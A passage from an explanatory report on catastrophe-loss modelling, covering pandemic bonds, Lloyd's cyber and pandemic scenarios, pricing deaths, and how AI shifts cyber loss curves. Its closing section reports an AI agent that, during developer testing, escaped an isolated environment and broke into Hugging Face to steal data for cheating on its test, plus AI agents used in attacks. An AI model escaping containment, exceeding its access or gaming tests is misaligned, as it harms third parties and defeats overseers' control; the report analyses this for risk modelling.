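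Kim replied that public money had not been a reliable source of emergency funds, and that the facility had raised as much as it could. Munich Re's head of epidemic risk solutions said that the premium reflected the risk and was reasonable for a new product. Madhav and colleagues argue that nothing existing could have paid for COVID-19, so the fair test is whether the insurance added to the money available. Kim's reliability argument is the strongest of these, because a contract pays even when donors are distracted by their own emergencies. But the World Bank had already committed about $10 billion of new money to COVID-19 before the bonds paid, and it eventually planned to spend $160 billion over 15 months, more than 800 times the payout.

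Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes and earthquakes have little effect on the stock market, but COVID-19 caused losses on the bonds and in the market at the same time. Any new issue would probably have had to pay investors more for the same modelled expected loss. One buyer told Alloway that his firm would probably have bought a second series if it had excluded COVID-19.

### What followed

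Artemis' *World Bank shelves plan for PEF 2.0 & further pandemic cat bonds* (July 2020) reported that the World Bank had dropped its plan for a second version of the facility. The original facility closed on 30 April 2021. Devex's opinion piece *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argued that the world needed to prepare better for the next outbreak and that shelving the scheme did the opposite. In *Pandemic bonds* (2021), the UK Government Actuary's Department still saw an appetite for passing pandemic risk to financial markets.

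The largest change since then has been towards paying for preparation, which the old facility could not do, even for countries next door to an outbreak. The Pandemic Fund, which makes grants to low- and middle-income countries, finances prevention and preparedness as well as response. Its *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025) sets out the standing rules for emergencies that it adopted that year, based on its experience with mpox. The Pandemic Fund (2026) has also introduced a funding window for countries with high risk and high need, with a ceiling set in advance for eligible countries that it has not funded before. Estimates of pandemic risk therefore help decide where money goes before an outbreak, rather than whether it goes after one.

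Trigger-based cover continues on a smaller scale. Madhav and colleagues describe a policy from African Risk Capacity, a regional insurance pool, that covers Senegal for meningitis and Ebola-like viruses. For the viruses, it counts laboratory-confirmed cases and aims to pay in the earliest stages of an outbreak, when case counts are least certain. In June 2024 Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, created a fund of up to $500 million to buy vaccines once the WHO declares an emergency or a pandemic. A committee makes the final decision, which avoids thresholds that an outbreak can narrowly miss. However, countries cannot easily predict when the fund will pay, and a modeller would struggle to estimate the probability that it will.

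A playbook produced for the G20 lists complicated triggers among the reasons money for health emergencies arrived late, along with requirements for emergency declarations and slow approvals within countries. Some contracts exclude influenza because it could cause claims everywhere at once, and some exclude biological attacks and the accidental release of engineered pathogens. The price of a bond with the latter exclusions would contain no information about laboratory accidents or attacks, even if the bond had an accurate loss curve and a fast trigger.

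## Putting cyber and pandemic losses on one scale

The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out based on counts of cases and deaths, while cyber catastrophe models produce insured losses in dollars. Comparing cyber and pandemic losses requires a common unit. Since 2023, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have published a series of scenarios that measure a cyber attack on payments systems, a pandemic and several other catastrophes by the global economic output lost over five years.

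### Lost output as a common unit

The *Cambridge Global Risk Index 2018 Methodology* (2018) sets out the arithmetic for an earlier Cambridge centre project on cities. Each event removes a percentage of a city's output in the first year, and the shortfall shrinks over the next four years as the city recovers. Suppose a city produces $500 billion a year and an event cuts that by 10%, or $50 billion. If the city has recovered 50% of the shortfall in the second year, 75% in the third, 90% in the fourth and all of it in the fifth, the losses in those years are $25 billion, $12.5 billion, $5 billion and nothing. The five-year total is $92.5 billion. Multiplying by the event's yearly probability, say 1%, gives an expected loss of about $0.9 billion a year.

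Lloyd's has used the term "GDP at risk" in two senses. In its 2015 grid scenario, it meant the loss if the blackout happened. In its City Risk Index, a ranking of cities that first appeared the same year, "GDP@Risk" is the loss multiplied by its probability. A forum post, *Lloyd's of London and less-than-catastrophic risk*, points out that the index figure also differs from "value at risk" in finance, which is the loss at a chosen probability. Here, "GDP at risk" means the loss if the event happens, and the index figure is treated as an expected loss.

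### The two scenarios

In the cyber scenario, which Lloyd's (2023) published in October, attackers corrupt software that financial firms use to confirm transactions, so customers cannot pay for goods and banks cannot clear payments. The scenario has three levels of severity: the failure of key systems, self-spreading malware that disables firms for a long time and exposes their data, and damage to the transaction records and their backups. *Illuminating cyber crime*, a Lloyd's page on the scenario, lists no historical precedent for any of the three.

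Lloyd's (2024) followed with a pandemic scenario in December 2024. *Human pandemic*, a summary for businesses, describes the lowest level as a local outbreak of a deadly disease that spreads poorly, with SARS and MERS as historical references. The middle level is a global pandemic that kills less than 1% of those infected, with COVID-19 as the reference. At the highest level, the disease kills more than 5% of those infected, and Lloyd's gives no historical reference.

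| | Payments-system attack | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the lowest level | $2.2tn | $7.3tn |
| Loss at the middle level | about $9tn (derived) | unpublished |
| Loss at the highest level | $16tn | $41.7tn |
| Average loss, weighted by probability | $3.5tn | $13.6tn |
| Probabilities, from lowest level to highest | 3.32%, 0.50%, 0.12% | about 2.9% in total (derived) |
| Expected loss | $140bn | $396bn |

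Lloyd's did not include the middle cyber loss in its announcement, but the other figures determine it. The three probabilities add up to 3.94%, so the middle loss *M* has to satisfy

3.32% × 2.2 + 0.50% × *M* + 0.12% × 16 = 3.94% × 3.5,

which gives *M* ≈ $9.1 trillion. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's puts the lowest loss at $2.3 trillion instead of $2.2 trillion, and that small change lowers *M* to $8.5 trillion.

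Dividing the expected pandemic loss by the average loss of $13.6 trillion gives a total probability of 2.9%. Lloyd's has not published how that probability splits between the three severity levels, but the highest level can't have a probability above about 0.53%. Otherwise, the average would exceed $13.6 trillion even if every other pandemic were of the mildest kind.

Lloyd's equates a pandemic loss of $41.7 trillion with 6.4% of world output, which implies that its model assumes about $650 trillion of output over five years. The average pandemic therefore costs about 2.1% of world output for the period, and the average cyber attack about 0.5%.

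### Both perils on one chart

On a chart with lost output along the bottom and probability up the side, each scenario becomes a short exceedance-probability curve:

| Lost output of at least | Payments-system attack | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| $2.2tn | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| $7.3tn | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| $16tn | 0.12% | at most 2.1% |
| $41.7tn | none | at most 0.5% |

The cyber curve starts above the pandemic curve and then falls well below it. A loss of at least $7.3 trillion is almost five times as likely to come from a pandemic as from an attack on payments. The crossing means little because the pandemic scenario includes no event that costs less than $7.3 trillion. Adding pandemics that cost $3 trillion or $5 trillion would raise the pandemic figure in the table's first row, possibly above the cyber one.

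The expected losses depend heavily on the mildest levels. The mildest cyber level contributes 3.32% of $2.2 trillion, or $73 billion, which is more than half of the $140 billion expected cyber loss. The expected pandemic loss would still be about $212 billion if every pandemic cost only $7.3 trillion.

Other perils in the series can be plotted on the same chart. A volcanic eruption costs between $1.3 trillion and $4.8 trillion, with an expected loss of $14 billion, according to Lloyd's (2024). A solar storm costs between $1.2 trillion and $9.1 trillion, with an expected loss of $17 billion, according to *Solar storm could result in US$17 billion global economic loss* (Insurance Business).

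However, the expected losses may not be comparable across the whole series. For a scenario of extreme weather and food shortages, Lloyd's (2023) gives an average loss of $5 trillion, probabilities that add up to 3.69%, and an expected loss of $711 billion. Multiplying the average loss by the total probability gives only about $185 billion. Extreme weather ranks above pandemics on the stated figure but below them on the recalculated one. Lloyd's treats the weather events as separate regional disasters that do not add up to one global loss, which may explain the gap. The cyber and pandemic scenarios are each a single global event whose losses can be added across countries, and the published regional losses for the cyber attack sum to $3.4 trillion, close to the stated average.

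### Yearly or five-year probabilities

Lloyd's defines each probability in its glossary as the chance of the scenario "occurring in the next five years". But it labels the three cyber probabilities "1 in 30-year", "1 in 200-year" and "1 in 1,000 year", which fits only if the probabilities are yearly. For example, a yearly probability of 3.32% corresponds to about one event every 30 years.

| Cyber level | Stated probability | Return period if yearly | Five-year chance if yearly | Return period if five-year |
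|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3.32% | 30 years | 15.5% | 148 years |
| Middle | 0.50% | 200 years | 2.5% | 1,000 years |
| Highest | 0.12% | 833 years | 0.6% | 4,200 years |

The probabilities are almost certainly annual rather than five-year. The glossary gives "average annual loss" as another name for expected loss, and a five-year probability would not produce an annual figure. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies also multiplied five-year losses by annual probabilities in its 2018 method. The extreme-weather scenario has a 2.29% event labelled "1 in 50-year", which roughly matches the 44 years implied by an annual probability but is far from the 216 years implied by a five-year one.

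The pandemic figure also makes more sense as a yearly probability. A 2.9% chance each year means one pandemic every 34 years on average, close to the 33 to 50 years Madhav and colleagues estimated for a death toll like that of COVID-19. A 2.9% chance over five years would mean one about every 170 years.

The lack of any cyber event costing close to $2.2 trillion in the past 25 years is slight evidence against the yearly reading for cyber attacks. The chance of such a gap is 37% if the probabilities are yearly and 82% if they cover five years, which favours the five-year reading by about two to one. That isn't enough to outweigh the labels, and the gap could equally mean that Lloyd's put the yearly rate too high. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's describes the scenario as an extreme outcome, since payments firms mostly run their own software and have few components in common, and one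 in 30 years is a high frequency for an attack of that kind.

A reader who took the definition literally would put the average cyber loss at $28 billion a year instead of $140 billion. This mistake would not change the ranking of the two perils if both scenarios used the same convention. But the convention changes either loss fivefold, and the pandemic's expected loss is only 2.8 times the cyber one. If the pandemic probabilities covered five years and the cyber ones covered one, the expected pandemic loss would be about $79 billion a year, which is below the cyber loss. Lloyd's has not published labels for the pandemic levels that would rule this out, but it is unlikely because the pandemic probabilities match other estimates of pandemic frequency when read as yearly.

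### The lowest pandemic level and SARS

The 2003 SARS outbreak lasted about six months and killed fewer than 800 people. In a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), Lee and McKibbin estimated its worldwide cost with a model of trade and investment between countries. The direct medical costs were tiny. Most of the loss came from people avoiding shops and travel, higher costs in service industries, and investors demanding a higher return to put money into China and Hong Kong. They put the total at close to $40 billion for 2003, or $54 billion if investors expected the disease to come back every year.

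Even that may be too high. *The economic impact of SARS* (2008) checked national statistics for dips that coincided with the outbreak and found a much smaller effect than the models had suggested. MERS, the other reference outbreak, cost South Korea about $10 billion in 2015, according to *The Spatial Allocation of Hospitals With Negative Pressure Isolation Rooms in Korea*. *Infectious disease and economics* gives an estimate of $5 billion a year in lost tourism in Saudi Arabia.

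The $7.3 trillion at the lowest level is about 180 times the SARS estimate. The world economy has grown since 2003, and China's share of it has grown faster. McKibbin told The Japan Times in January 2020 that the new coronavirus could cost three or four times as much as SARS for that reason alone. Four times the $40 billion SARS estimate is $160 billion, and the scenario's figure is about 46 times that. It also exceeds the $4.5 trillion of output that the Geneva Association estimated the world lost to COVID-19 in 2020, though the scenario covers five years of losses and the estimate covers only one.

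The method may explain the gap. The lowest pandemic level in the 2018 city index was a local epidemic, such as SARS, that frightened tourists away from one city. If the 2024 model added up similar local losses across 107 countries, its lowest level would represent local epidemics nearly everywhere at once. This is a guess, since Lloyd's has not published the calculation. The gap may also exist because the scenario includes lockdowns, which governments would perhaps impose more readily after COVID-19. Whatever the reason, an epidemic that costs $7.3 trillion is not economically comparable to SARS.

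The pandemic's expected loss would still exceed that of the payments attack if the lowest level cost $160 billion and nothing else changed. It would fall by at most $170 billion, because the published average limits the probability of the lowest level to about 2.4%. The remaining loss would be at least $226 billion, compared with $140 billion for the payments attack.

The middle level is harder to check. Its reference is COVID-19, but Lloyd's did not publish a loss for that level or, as Cohn (2024) reported for Reuters, an estimate of what COVID-19 cost.

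The cyber scenario's losses are also far larger than those from past cyber events. NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion of damage, is the costliest precedent for which Lloyd's gives a figure. The loss at the scenario's lowest level is 220 times that, and about 34 times the largest loss in Johansmeyer's list of sixteen major cyber events. The vendors' estimates of the worldwide 1-in-200 insured loss, $20 billion to $46 billion, are 0.2% to 0.5% of the scenario's 1-in-200 loss of about $9 trillion.

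### What lost output leaves out

The measure counts only five years of losses, so it can miss part of the loss from slow disasters. Lloyd's expects a full recovery from the payments attack by the third year, so the measure captures nearly all of that loss. Recovery from the pandemic takes two years at the lowest level and about five at the middle one. At the highest level, Lloyd's expects the economy to struggle to return to its forecast path within five years. If world output stayed 2% below that path for another five years, that would add about $13 trillion to the $41.7 trillion lost in the first five. An event that permanently ended all economic activity would count as $650 trillion, which is the most the scale allows and only about 16 times the loss at the highest pandemic level.

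Output is also an imperfect measure of the loss within those five years. If a flood destroys houses, this does not itself reduce GDP, and rebuilding them adds to it. Deaths can raise output per head, because fewer people share the same land and machines. Lee and McKibbin cite a study that found income per head grew faster in the 1920s in American states hit harder by the 1918 influenza.

Measuring losses in dollars gives the most weight to the richest places. Of the $3.4 trillion in regional losses from the payments attack, $1,127.5 billion falls on North America and $41.6 billion on Africa, or roughly $3,000 and $28 per person. Part of this gap is real, because rich economies depend more on electronic payments, but part arises because the same disruption costs fewer dollars where people earn less. In the pandemic scenario, Lloyd's finds the largest dollar loss in North America, at $3.2 trillion,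 but expects some countries in Africa, South America and South Asia to lose the most relative to the size of their economies.

Suppose people in one country produce $50,000 each and lose 1% of it, while people in another produce $1,000 each and lose 10%. The loss is $500 per person in the first country and $100 in the second, so in dollars the first country's disaster is five times worse per person. Weighting each dollar by the inverse of income makes the second country's disaster ten times worse. Neither method is neutral, and the Lloyd's scenarios use unweighted dollars.

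The City Risk Index shows the effect for a wide range of perils. Slides from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2015) describe a 2015 version that combined 18 threats, 301 cities and three severities, for a total of 16,254 scenarios. The 2018 version covers 22 threats and 279 cities. In *Man-made risks forecast to cost world's cities $320bn each year on average*, Lloyd's puts the average annual loss at $546.5 billion, or about 1.5% of the cities' combined output. Market crashes cost the most, at $103.3 billion, followed by wars between states at $80 billion. Ten cities account for almost a quarter of the total, more than all the cities of Africa, the Middle East and Latin America together. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that New York ranked first for both cyber attacks and pandemics. The ranking partly reflects New York's wealth and doesn't mean that New Yorkers are more likely than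 people elsewhere to die in a pandemic.

The index ranks threats by average loss, which doesn't show how large the worst losses are. In Los Angeles, the average annual loss from earthquakes is $2.7 billion, but the worst earthquake in the index costs the city $380.4 billion, about 140 times as much. The Cambridge team assumed that events are generally independent when it added up the average losses. The total doesn't depend on that assumption, but a curve of the whole world's losses in bad years would, and the assumption would often fail because a pandemic or a market crash strikes many cities together. The perils also overlap, since a cyber attack can cause a power outage. The worst cyber event in the 2018 index is an attack on the power grid that leaves a city without electricity for six months, while the worst event under "power outage" lasts ten days.

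Lost output includes harm that nobody has insured, which is its main advantage over insurers' curves. A scale of insured losses would rank perils largely by what insurers had agreed to cover. Lloyd's put the world's cyber premiums at just over $9 billion in 2022, a tiny fraction of a $3.5 trillion loss. Most of the output lost to COVID-19 was uninsured too.

### Putting a price on deaths

According to Global Security Mag, the 2015 index's measure can "combine and compare" costly disruptions such as market crashes with deadly natural catastrophes. But the index counts deaths only through lost output, as the grid scenario does. Lost output comes to about $50 million per death for SARS and $260 million for MERS in South Korea, where 38 people died. For COVID-19 it is about $0.4 million, based on the output lost in 2020 and the roughly 11.5 million direct deaths of 2020 and 2021. Small outbreaks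 of a frightening disease therefore rank much higher by lost output than by deaths.

Economists have two main ways to include deaths in a total dollar loss. The older one, which Lee and McKibbin describe, counts the future earnings lost with each death. A 25-year-old who would have earned $30,000 a year for 40 years counts as $1.2 million before discounting, and a retired person counts as nothing. Most people who died of COVID-19 were old, so this method would miss much of the harm.

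The other way starts from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 workers each accept an extra $100 a year for a job that raises their yearly risk of death by one in 100,000, the group receives $10 million in total and can expect one extra death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life, and US government agencies use figures somewhat above it. Poorer people can pay less, so analysts often scale the figure by income. Scaling it proportionally gives roughly $1.6 million for someone on the world's average income and under $100,000 for someone in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

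The choice between these values can reverse the ranking of events. Lloyd's gives no death tolls for its scenarios, so suppose that the lowest pandemic level kills one million people and that the payments attack kills nobody:

| Event | Lost output | Total at $0.1m per death | Total at $3m per death | Total at $10m per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cyber level | $16tn | $16tn | $16tn | $16tn |
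| Middle cyber level | about $9tn | $9tn | $9tn | $9tn |
| Lowest pandemic level, with one million deaths | $7.3tn | $7.4tn | $10.3tn | $17.3tn |

The pandemic ranks last at the lowest value per death, second at the middle one and first at the highest. It overtakes the middle cyber level at $1.7 million per death and the highest cyber level at $8.7 million. The first threshold is almost exactly the value for someone on the world's average income. Both thresholds depend on the death toll. With 800 deaths, as in SARS, even $10 million per death would add only $8 billion and leave the order unchanged.

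The same reversal happens with real events. Congo's 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak killed almost 2,300 people, while the NotPetya malware attack mostly cost companies money. Counting only its deaths, the outbreak ranks above NotPetya if each death is valued at more than about $4.3 million. The deaths come to $23 billion at the American value but about $0.2 billion at the Congolese value, which puts the outbreak far below NotPetya. Many economists avoid this result by using one value for everyone, but they then have to decide whose value to use.

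The method stops working for very large catastrophes. A pandemic that infected 30% of the world and killed 5% of those infected, which is roughly the threshold for the highest Lloyd's level, would cause 120 million deaths. At $10 million each, that is $1,200 trillion, nearly twice the world's output over the following five years and more than anyone could pay. The $10 million figure is based on what people give up to avoid a very small risk to themselves, so multiplying it by a large share of the population is a poor guide to what a society would give up to survive.

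The dollar value placed on a death matters less when comparing the two perils as a whole. The pandemic scenario has the higher expected loss even if deaths are valued at zero, and a payments attack would probably kill far fewer people, so any positive value per death widens the gap. Ranking two events requires a dollar value per death only when one causes the larger financial loss and the other kills more people.

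### Keeping deaths and money apart

Industrial safety engineers usually count deaths directly. They plot a frequency-fatality (F-N) curve, which shows how often accidents kill at least *N* people. It is an exceedance-probability curve with deaths in place of dollars. Regulators draw a line that the curve should not cross. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers an accident that kills 50 or more people an intolerable risk if its probability is above one in 5,000 a year. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants allow accidents with ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents with 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. The permitted frequency falls a hundredfold when deaths rise tenfold, so one accident with 100 deaths counts as worse than ten accidents with ten deaths each.

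The revised pandemic curve from Madhav and colleagues is already a curve of this kind, with 68 million deaths at 1-in-100. No such curve exists for cyber attacks, because the vendors model insurance claims and Lloyd's models economic output. An analyst would have to estimate deaths from failed hospitals, shortages and blackouts, with almost no record to calibrate the estimates. NotPetya would barely appear on a chart of deaths alone, and SARS would look trivial. The regulators' lines would not transfer easily either, because they apply to a plant that an authority can refuse to license, and natural pandemics are not subject to licensing.

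National risk registers rate risks on several dimensions. The British government's register, for example, scores a plausible worst case of each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. The impact score covers deaths, injuries, economic cost, disruption to essential services and other harms. Readers can see whether a risk is serious because it would kill people or because it would cut off electricity, which a single dollar figure would not show.

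However, an overall score still combines the dimensions. Suppose a register gives the top score to any event with more than 1,000 deaths or more than £10 billion of damage. This implicitly values each death at £10 million. Some AI laws do something similar when they define a catastrophe by either a number of deaths or a sum of money. A top band also has no upper limit, so an epidemic with 2,000 deaths and one with 20 million would get the same impact score. A loss curve would place the second 10,000 times further along the axis.

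## How AI changes the frequency and size of modelled losses

AI can change a loss curve without being modelled as a separate peril. If AI helps more people launch cyber attacks, a modeller raises the rates in the event set. If it lets each attack reach more companies, the modeller raises the loss from each event. Either change can double the average annual loss, but the two have quite different effects on the 1-in-200 loss.

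### Where AI enters a cyber model

CyberCube describes each event in its catalogue by an attacker, a method, a single point of failure and an impact. In the company's 2026 report *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum argue that AI can play a part in all four.

| What AI changes | Model input | Effect on the event table |
|---|---|---|
| More people able to attack, or more attempts each | Number of attackers and attempts | Higher rates |
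| Better odds for each attempt | Success rate | Higher rates |
| More victims per attack | Share of exposed companies reached | Larger losses |
| Faster attacks on newly found flaws | Share of companies still without the fix | Larger losses |
| Dependence on one AI provider | Exposure data and the list of events | New rows |
| Better defence | Success rate, companies reached, length of outage | Lower rates and smaller losses |

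The effects of changes to the first two inputs multiply. The earlier hypothetical example with five attacking groups gave a rate of 0.005 events a year. If AI doubled both the number of groups and their chance of success, the rate would rise to 0.02, or an average of one event every 50 years instead of one every 200.

Attackers' speed mostly affects an event's size. Laux and colleagues describe the time attackers need to exploit a flaw as collapsing from months to hours. In the earlier example of a flaw that exposes a million companies, an attack on day 60 could reach 250,000 of them, while an attack on day 2 could reach about 955,000. The event could therefore cost nearly four times as much before policy limits apply, even if such events were no more frequent.

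Reliance on a few AI companies adds new loss events. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that the clearest new problem for insurers is that many customers depend on the same few foundation models, the large AI models on which other companies build their products. A failure in one of these models could cause claims at many insurers at once.

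Insurers lack the data to estimate such a loss. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's model Claude, but cannot easily show what the company uses it for. Suppose 60% of the firms in the earlier cloud-outage example depend on one AI provider, none has a substitute, and the provider fails for three days. The insurer pays about $18 million if each of these firms loses 2% of its daily revenue, and about $134 million if each loses 15%, as in the cloud example.

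An AI service can also become unavailable for reasons that a model of technical outages would not cover. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its AI model Fable 5 three days after release. It returned on 1 July with new safeguards.

AI helps defenders too. Much of the evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Currat, Perry and Yong (2026), in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, report that Mozilla used early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, each a possible starting point for an attack. But they also report that 99% of the thousands of flaws Mythos had found in widely used software were still unfixed. AI could therefore raise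 the rate of attacks for some time before lowering it, which a model with a constant yearly rate cannot represent.

### The four-event table with changed inputs

Changing the inputs of the four-event example gives these results, based on the largest loss in each year:

| Change | Average annual loss | 1-in-200 loss | Tail value at risk beyond 1-in-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.7bn | $20bn | $52bn |
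| Every rate doubled | $1.4bn | $20bn | $84bn |
| Every loss doubled | $1.4bn | $40bn | $104bn |
| Every rate tripled | $2.1bn | $100bn | $100bn |
| Rates of the $1bn and $5bn events tripled | $1.3bn | $20bn | $52bn |
| Rate of the $100bn event tripled | $1.1bn | $100bn | $100bn |
| New $50bn event added at 0.004 a year | $0.9bn | $50bn | $70bn |
| Every rate halved | $0.35bn | $20bn | $36bn |

Doubling every rate raises the yearly chance of the $100 billion event from 0.2% to 0.4%. That is still below 0.5%, so the 1-in-200 loss stays at $20 billion. Tripling the rates raises the chance to 0.6%, and the 1-in-200 loss jumps to $100 billion. The 1-in-200 loss stays at $20 billion if the rates are multiplied by anything between about 0.42 and 2.5. An insurer that watched only this figure would see no change if its expected claims doubled and a fivefold rise if they tripled.

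The jump is so large because the table has only four events. On a smooth curve, doubling every rate halves every return period, so the old 1-in-400 loss becomes the new 1-in-200 loss. How much larger that loss is than the old 1-in-200 loss depends on how heavy the tail is. In Guy Carpenter's comparison of worldwide cyber losses, the three vendors' curves had different slopes between 1-in-50 and 1-in-200. If those slopes continued beyond 1-in-200, doubling every rate would raise the 1-in-200 loss by about 35% in CyberCube's model, 61% in Cyence's and 73% in Moody's. Doubling every loss would raise it by 100% in all three, ignoring policy limits.

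If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1, doubling the event rates raises the 1-in-200 loss by the same amount as doubling the size of every loss. If the exponent is below 1, doubling the rates raises it more.

### From a test result to a changed rate

The table also shows why a single "AI multiplier" is a poor way to adjust a model. Tripling the rates of the two smallest events adds more to the average annual loss than tripling the rate of the largest, but only tripling the largest event's rate changes the 1-in-200 loss. A modeller therefore has to decide which events AI makes more likely, and then by how much.

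Tests of AI systems measure something much narrower. Weiss's 2026 article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, describes tests of Mythos by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Currat and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks 181 times, compared with twice for the company's previous best model.

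That evidence doesn't justify multiplying attack rates by 90, because an attack has several steps. In an invented example, an attacker has a 10% chance of building a working exploit, a 50% chance of then avoiding detection, and a 10% chance of spreading widely enough to cause a catastrophe, so the overall chance is 0.5%. If AI raised only the first figure to 90%, the overall chance would rise ninefold to 4.5%. Even certain success at the first step would raise it only tenfold, to 5%.

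The gain from using AI to build exploits is smaller if attackers already have another way in. In January and February 2026, a criminal with little skill used AI to break into more than 600 Fortinet network-security devices in at least 55 countries. Laux and colleagues note that the attacker relied on weak passwords, not a flaw in the devices. AI still increased the number of victims, which a test of its ability to build exploits would not have predicted.

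Defences in the tests may also be weaker than those of large companies. The AI Security Institute said it could not be sure that Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Weiss adds that, in tests by the security company XBOW, Mythos and its predecessor differed less in their ability to find flaws when both had large computing budgets. A well-funded attacker might therefore gain less from the newer model than the headline comparison implies.

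The hardest input to estimate is the number of people who would attempt an attack. AI helps less skilled criminals much more than it helps governments that can already carry out a very large attack. If criminals mostly use AI for ordinary theft and extortion, the modeller should raise the rates of the smaller events. But some governments hold back because they fear retaliation, and if AI gave the same ability to people without that fear, the rate of the largest events might rise most. Test results cannot show who would choose to attack, because the testers instruct the AI system to do so.

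### What modellers and insurers have published

Moody's says AI is part of the reason that version 10 of its model has new estimates of attackers' behaviour. It is unclear how much these estimates changed the model's loss curve.

Version 6 of CyberCube's model lets insurers choose a "High" frequency mode, which simulates more attacks than usual. It is meant for periods when attacks become easier to launch or attackers become less inhibited. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that both may now be true, but does not give the size of the increase in attacks.

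The same article gives the chance of a bad year for insurers in CyberCube's current model, measured by the loss ratio (claims as a percentage of premiums). The loss ratio has a 25% chance of rising ten percentage points above an insurer's plan, a 10% chance of rising 20 points above it, and a low single-digit percentage chance of rising 30 points above it. CyberCube called Mythos a good reason to review these assumptions.

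According to CyberCube, loss ratios across the US cyber insurance industry already rose by an average of 30 points in 2019, as criminals began renting out ransomware. This shows how quickly a change in criminals' methods can affect claims, but it does not show that the assumed 3% yearly chance of such a rise is too low. At 3% a year, there was a 26% chance of at least one such year in a decade. Weiss estimates insured ransomware losses at $500 million in 2019 and between $4 billion and $6 billion in 2025.

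CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* calls on catastrophe modellers to begin including AI in their work. CyberCube expects this to become more necessary if companies come to depend on AI for their core operations, because computing, cloud and AI providers could then become shared points of failure.

In *Cyber insurance* (2026), the reinsurer Munich Re expects AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to affect the frequency of attacks more than their severity in the near term. The company says in The Star's *Munich Re* (2026) that publicly reported ransomware attacks rose by nearly 50% in 2025. Raising every rate in the four-event table by 50% would increase the average annual loss to $1.05 billion but leave the 1-in-200 loss at $20 billion.

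Claims data are more reassuring. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) found that customers reported about as many incidents in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, but the average claim was more than 50% smaller and claims above €1 million were about 30% less frequent. Allianz attributes the improvement to larger companies' spending on security. The two sets of figures are compatible, because one counts attacks that became public and the other counts claims by one insurer's customers. Neither is strong evidence about catastrophes, since most of these attacks hit one company at a time.

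Munich Re also thinks technologies for preventing and recovering from attacks could reduce the frequency and severity of claims, according to Insurance Business' *Munich Re tech radar flags AI, cyber, and climate as top strategic*.

Cyber insurance prices have fallen while reported attacks have increased. Insurance Business' *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* cites data from the broker Lockton showing that average cyber premiums fell by about 11% in 2025. If claims stayed the same, that price cut would raise a loss ratio of 50% to 56%. CyberCube's probabilities exclude this effect.

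Lezzi, of the insurer Beazley, told Insurance Business in *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?* that he was most concerned about losses affecting many customers at once, especially as systems like Mythos become cheaper and easier to obtain. Beazley has written its own cyber catastrophe scenarios.

Supervisors have responded quickly to Mythos but have not quantified its effect on risk. In a joint statement in May 2026, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury asked financial firms to improve how they manage software flaws, suppliers and recovery from attacks. The European Central Bank asked banks to plan for a greater likelihood of severe disruption. Australia's prudential regulator expects models like Mythos to increase the probability, speed and scale of attacks, which would raise the rates and losses in an event table. Most of these statements concern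 firms' own defences rather than the claims cyber insurers might face.

Currat and colleagues warn insurers that existing stress tests may not capture a case in which one AI model finds and exploits thousands of flaws across connected systems. In 2022, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority tested insurers against a cloud outage, a mass data theft and widespread ransomware. It then urged the market to agree on how likely such extreme losses were. Supervisors need an agreed starting rate before they can multiply it to account for AI.

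It is unclear whether Lloyd's, Swiss Re, the Prudential Regulation Authority or EIOPA has quantified AI's effect on cyber catastrophe losses. Lloyd's is replacing one of its compulsory cyber scenarios, but it is unclear whether AI is part of the reason.

### Attacks by AI agents in 2026

In February 2026, according to Currat and colleagues, a single hacker used commercial AI coding agents to breach nine Mexican government agencies. One agent carried out an estimated 75% of the remote activity. In July, an AI agent conducted a ransomware attack, known as JadePuffer, from the break-in to the ransom demand. Laux and colleagues call it the first documented case of its kind. Both cases are reasons to raise the number of capable attackers in a cyber model. Neither was a catastrophe for insurers, and two cases are too few to estimate how large the increase should be.

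The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is harder to fit into a cyber model because no human attacker ordered it. According to Laux and colleagues, it happened in July 2026 during tests of a new OpenAI model. An AI agent used previously unknown software flaws to escape an isolated environment and reach a machine with internet access. It then broke into Hugging Face to steal information it could use to cheat on the test.

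CyberCube classifies the breach as an "Automated Decision Failure", a category for harmful decisions by AI systems, separate from attacks in which people use AI as a tool. The distinction affects insurance as well as modelling. Laux and colleagues note that cyber policies distinguish between malicious and accidental acts, and an agent's unauthorised break-in does not fit neatly into either category.

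A modeller would also need a different formula for the rate. Counting hostile groups is no use when the source is a developer's own test. One alternative multiplies the number of large tests a year, the chance that agents escape from one, and the chance that an escape damages a service many companies use. With invented figures of 100 tests, one escape per 100 tests and one damaging escape in 200, the rate is

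100 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.005 a year.

AI developers could count their tests and escapes, but insurers cannot do so from outside, and the third figure would remain a judgement. Even the escape rate is uncertain after one incident. If a year of testing produced exactly one escape, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 40 years to five or six a year. Laux and colleagues say that Anthropic has admitted similar incidents, which makes the lowest of these rates implausible.

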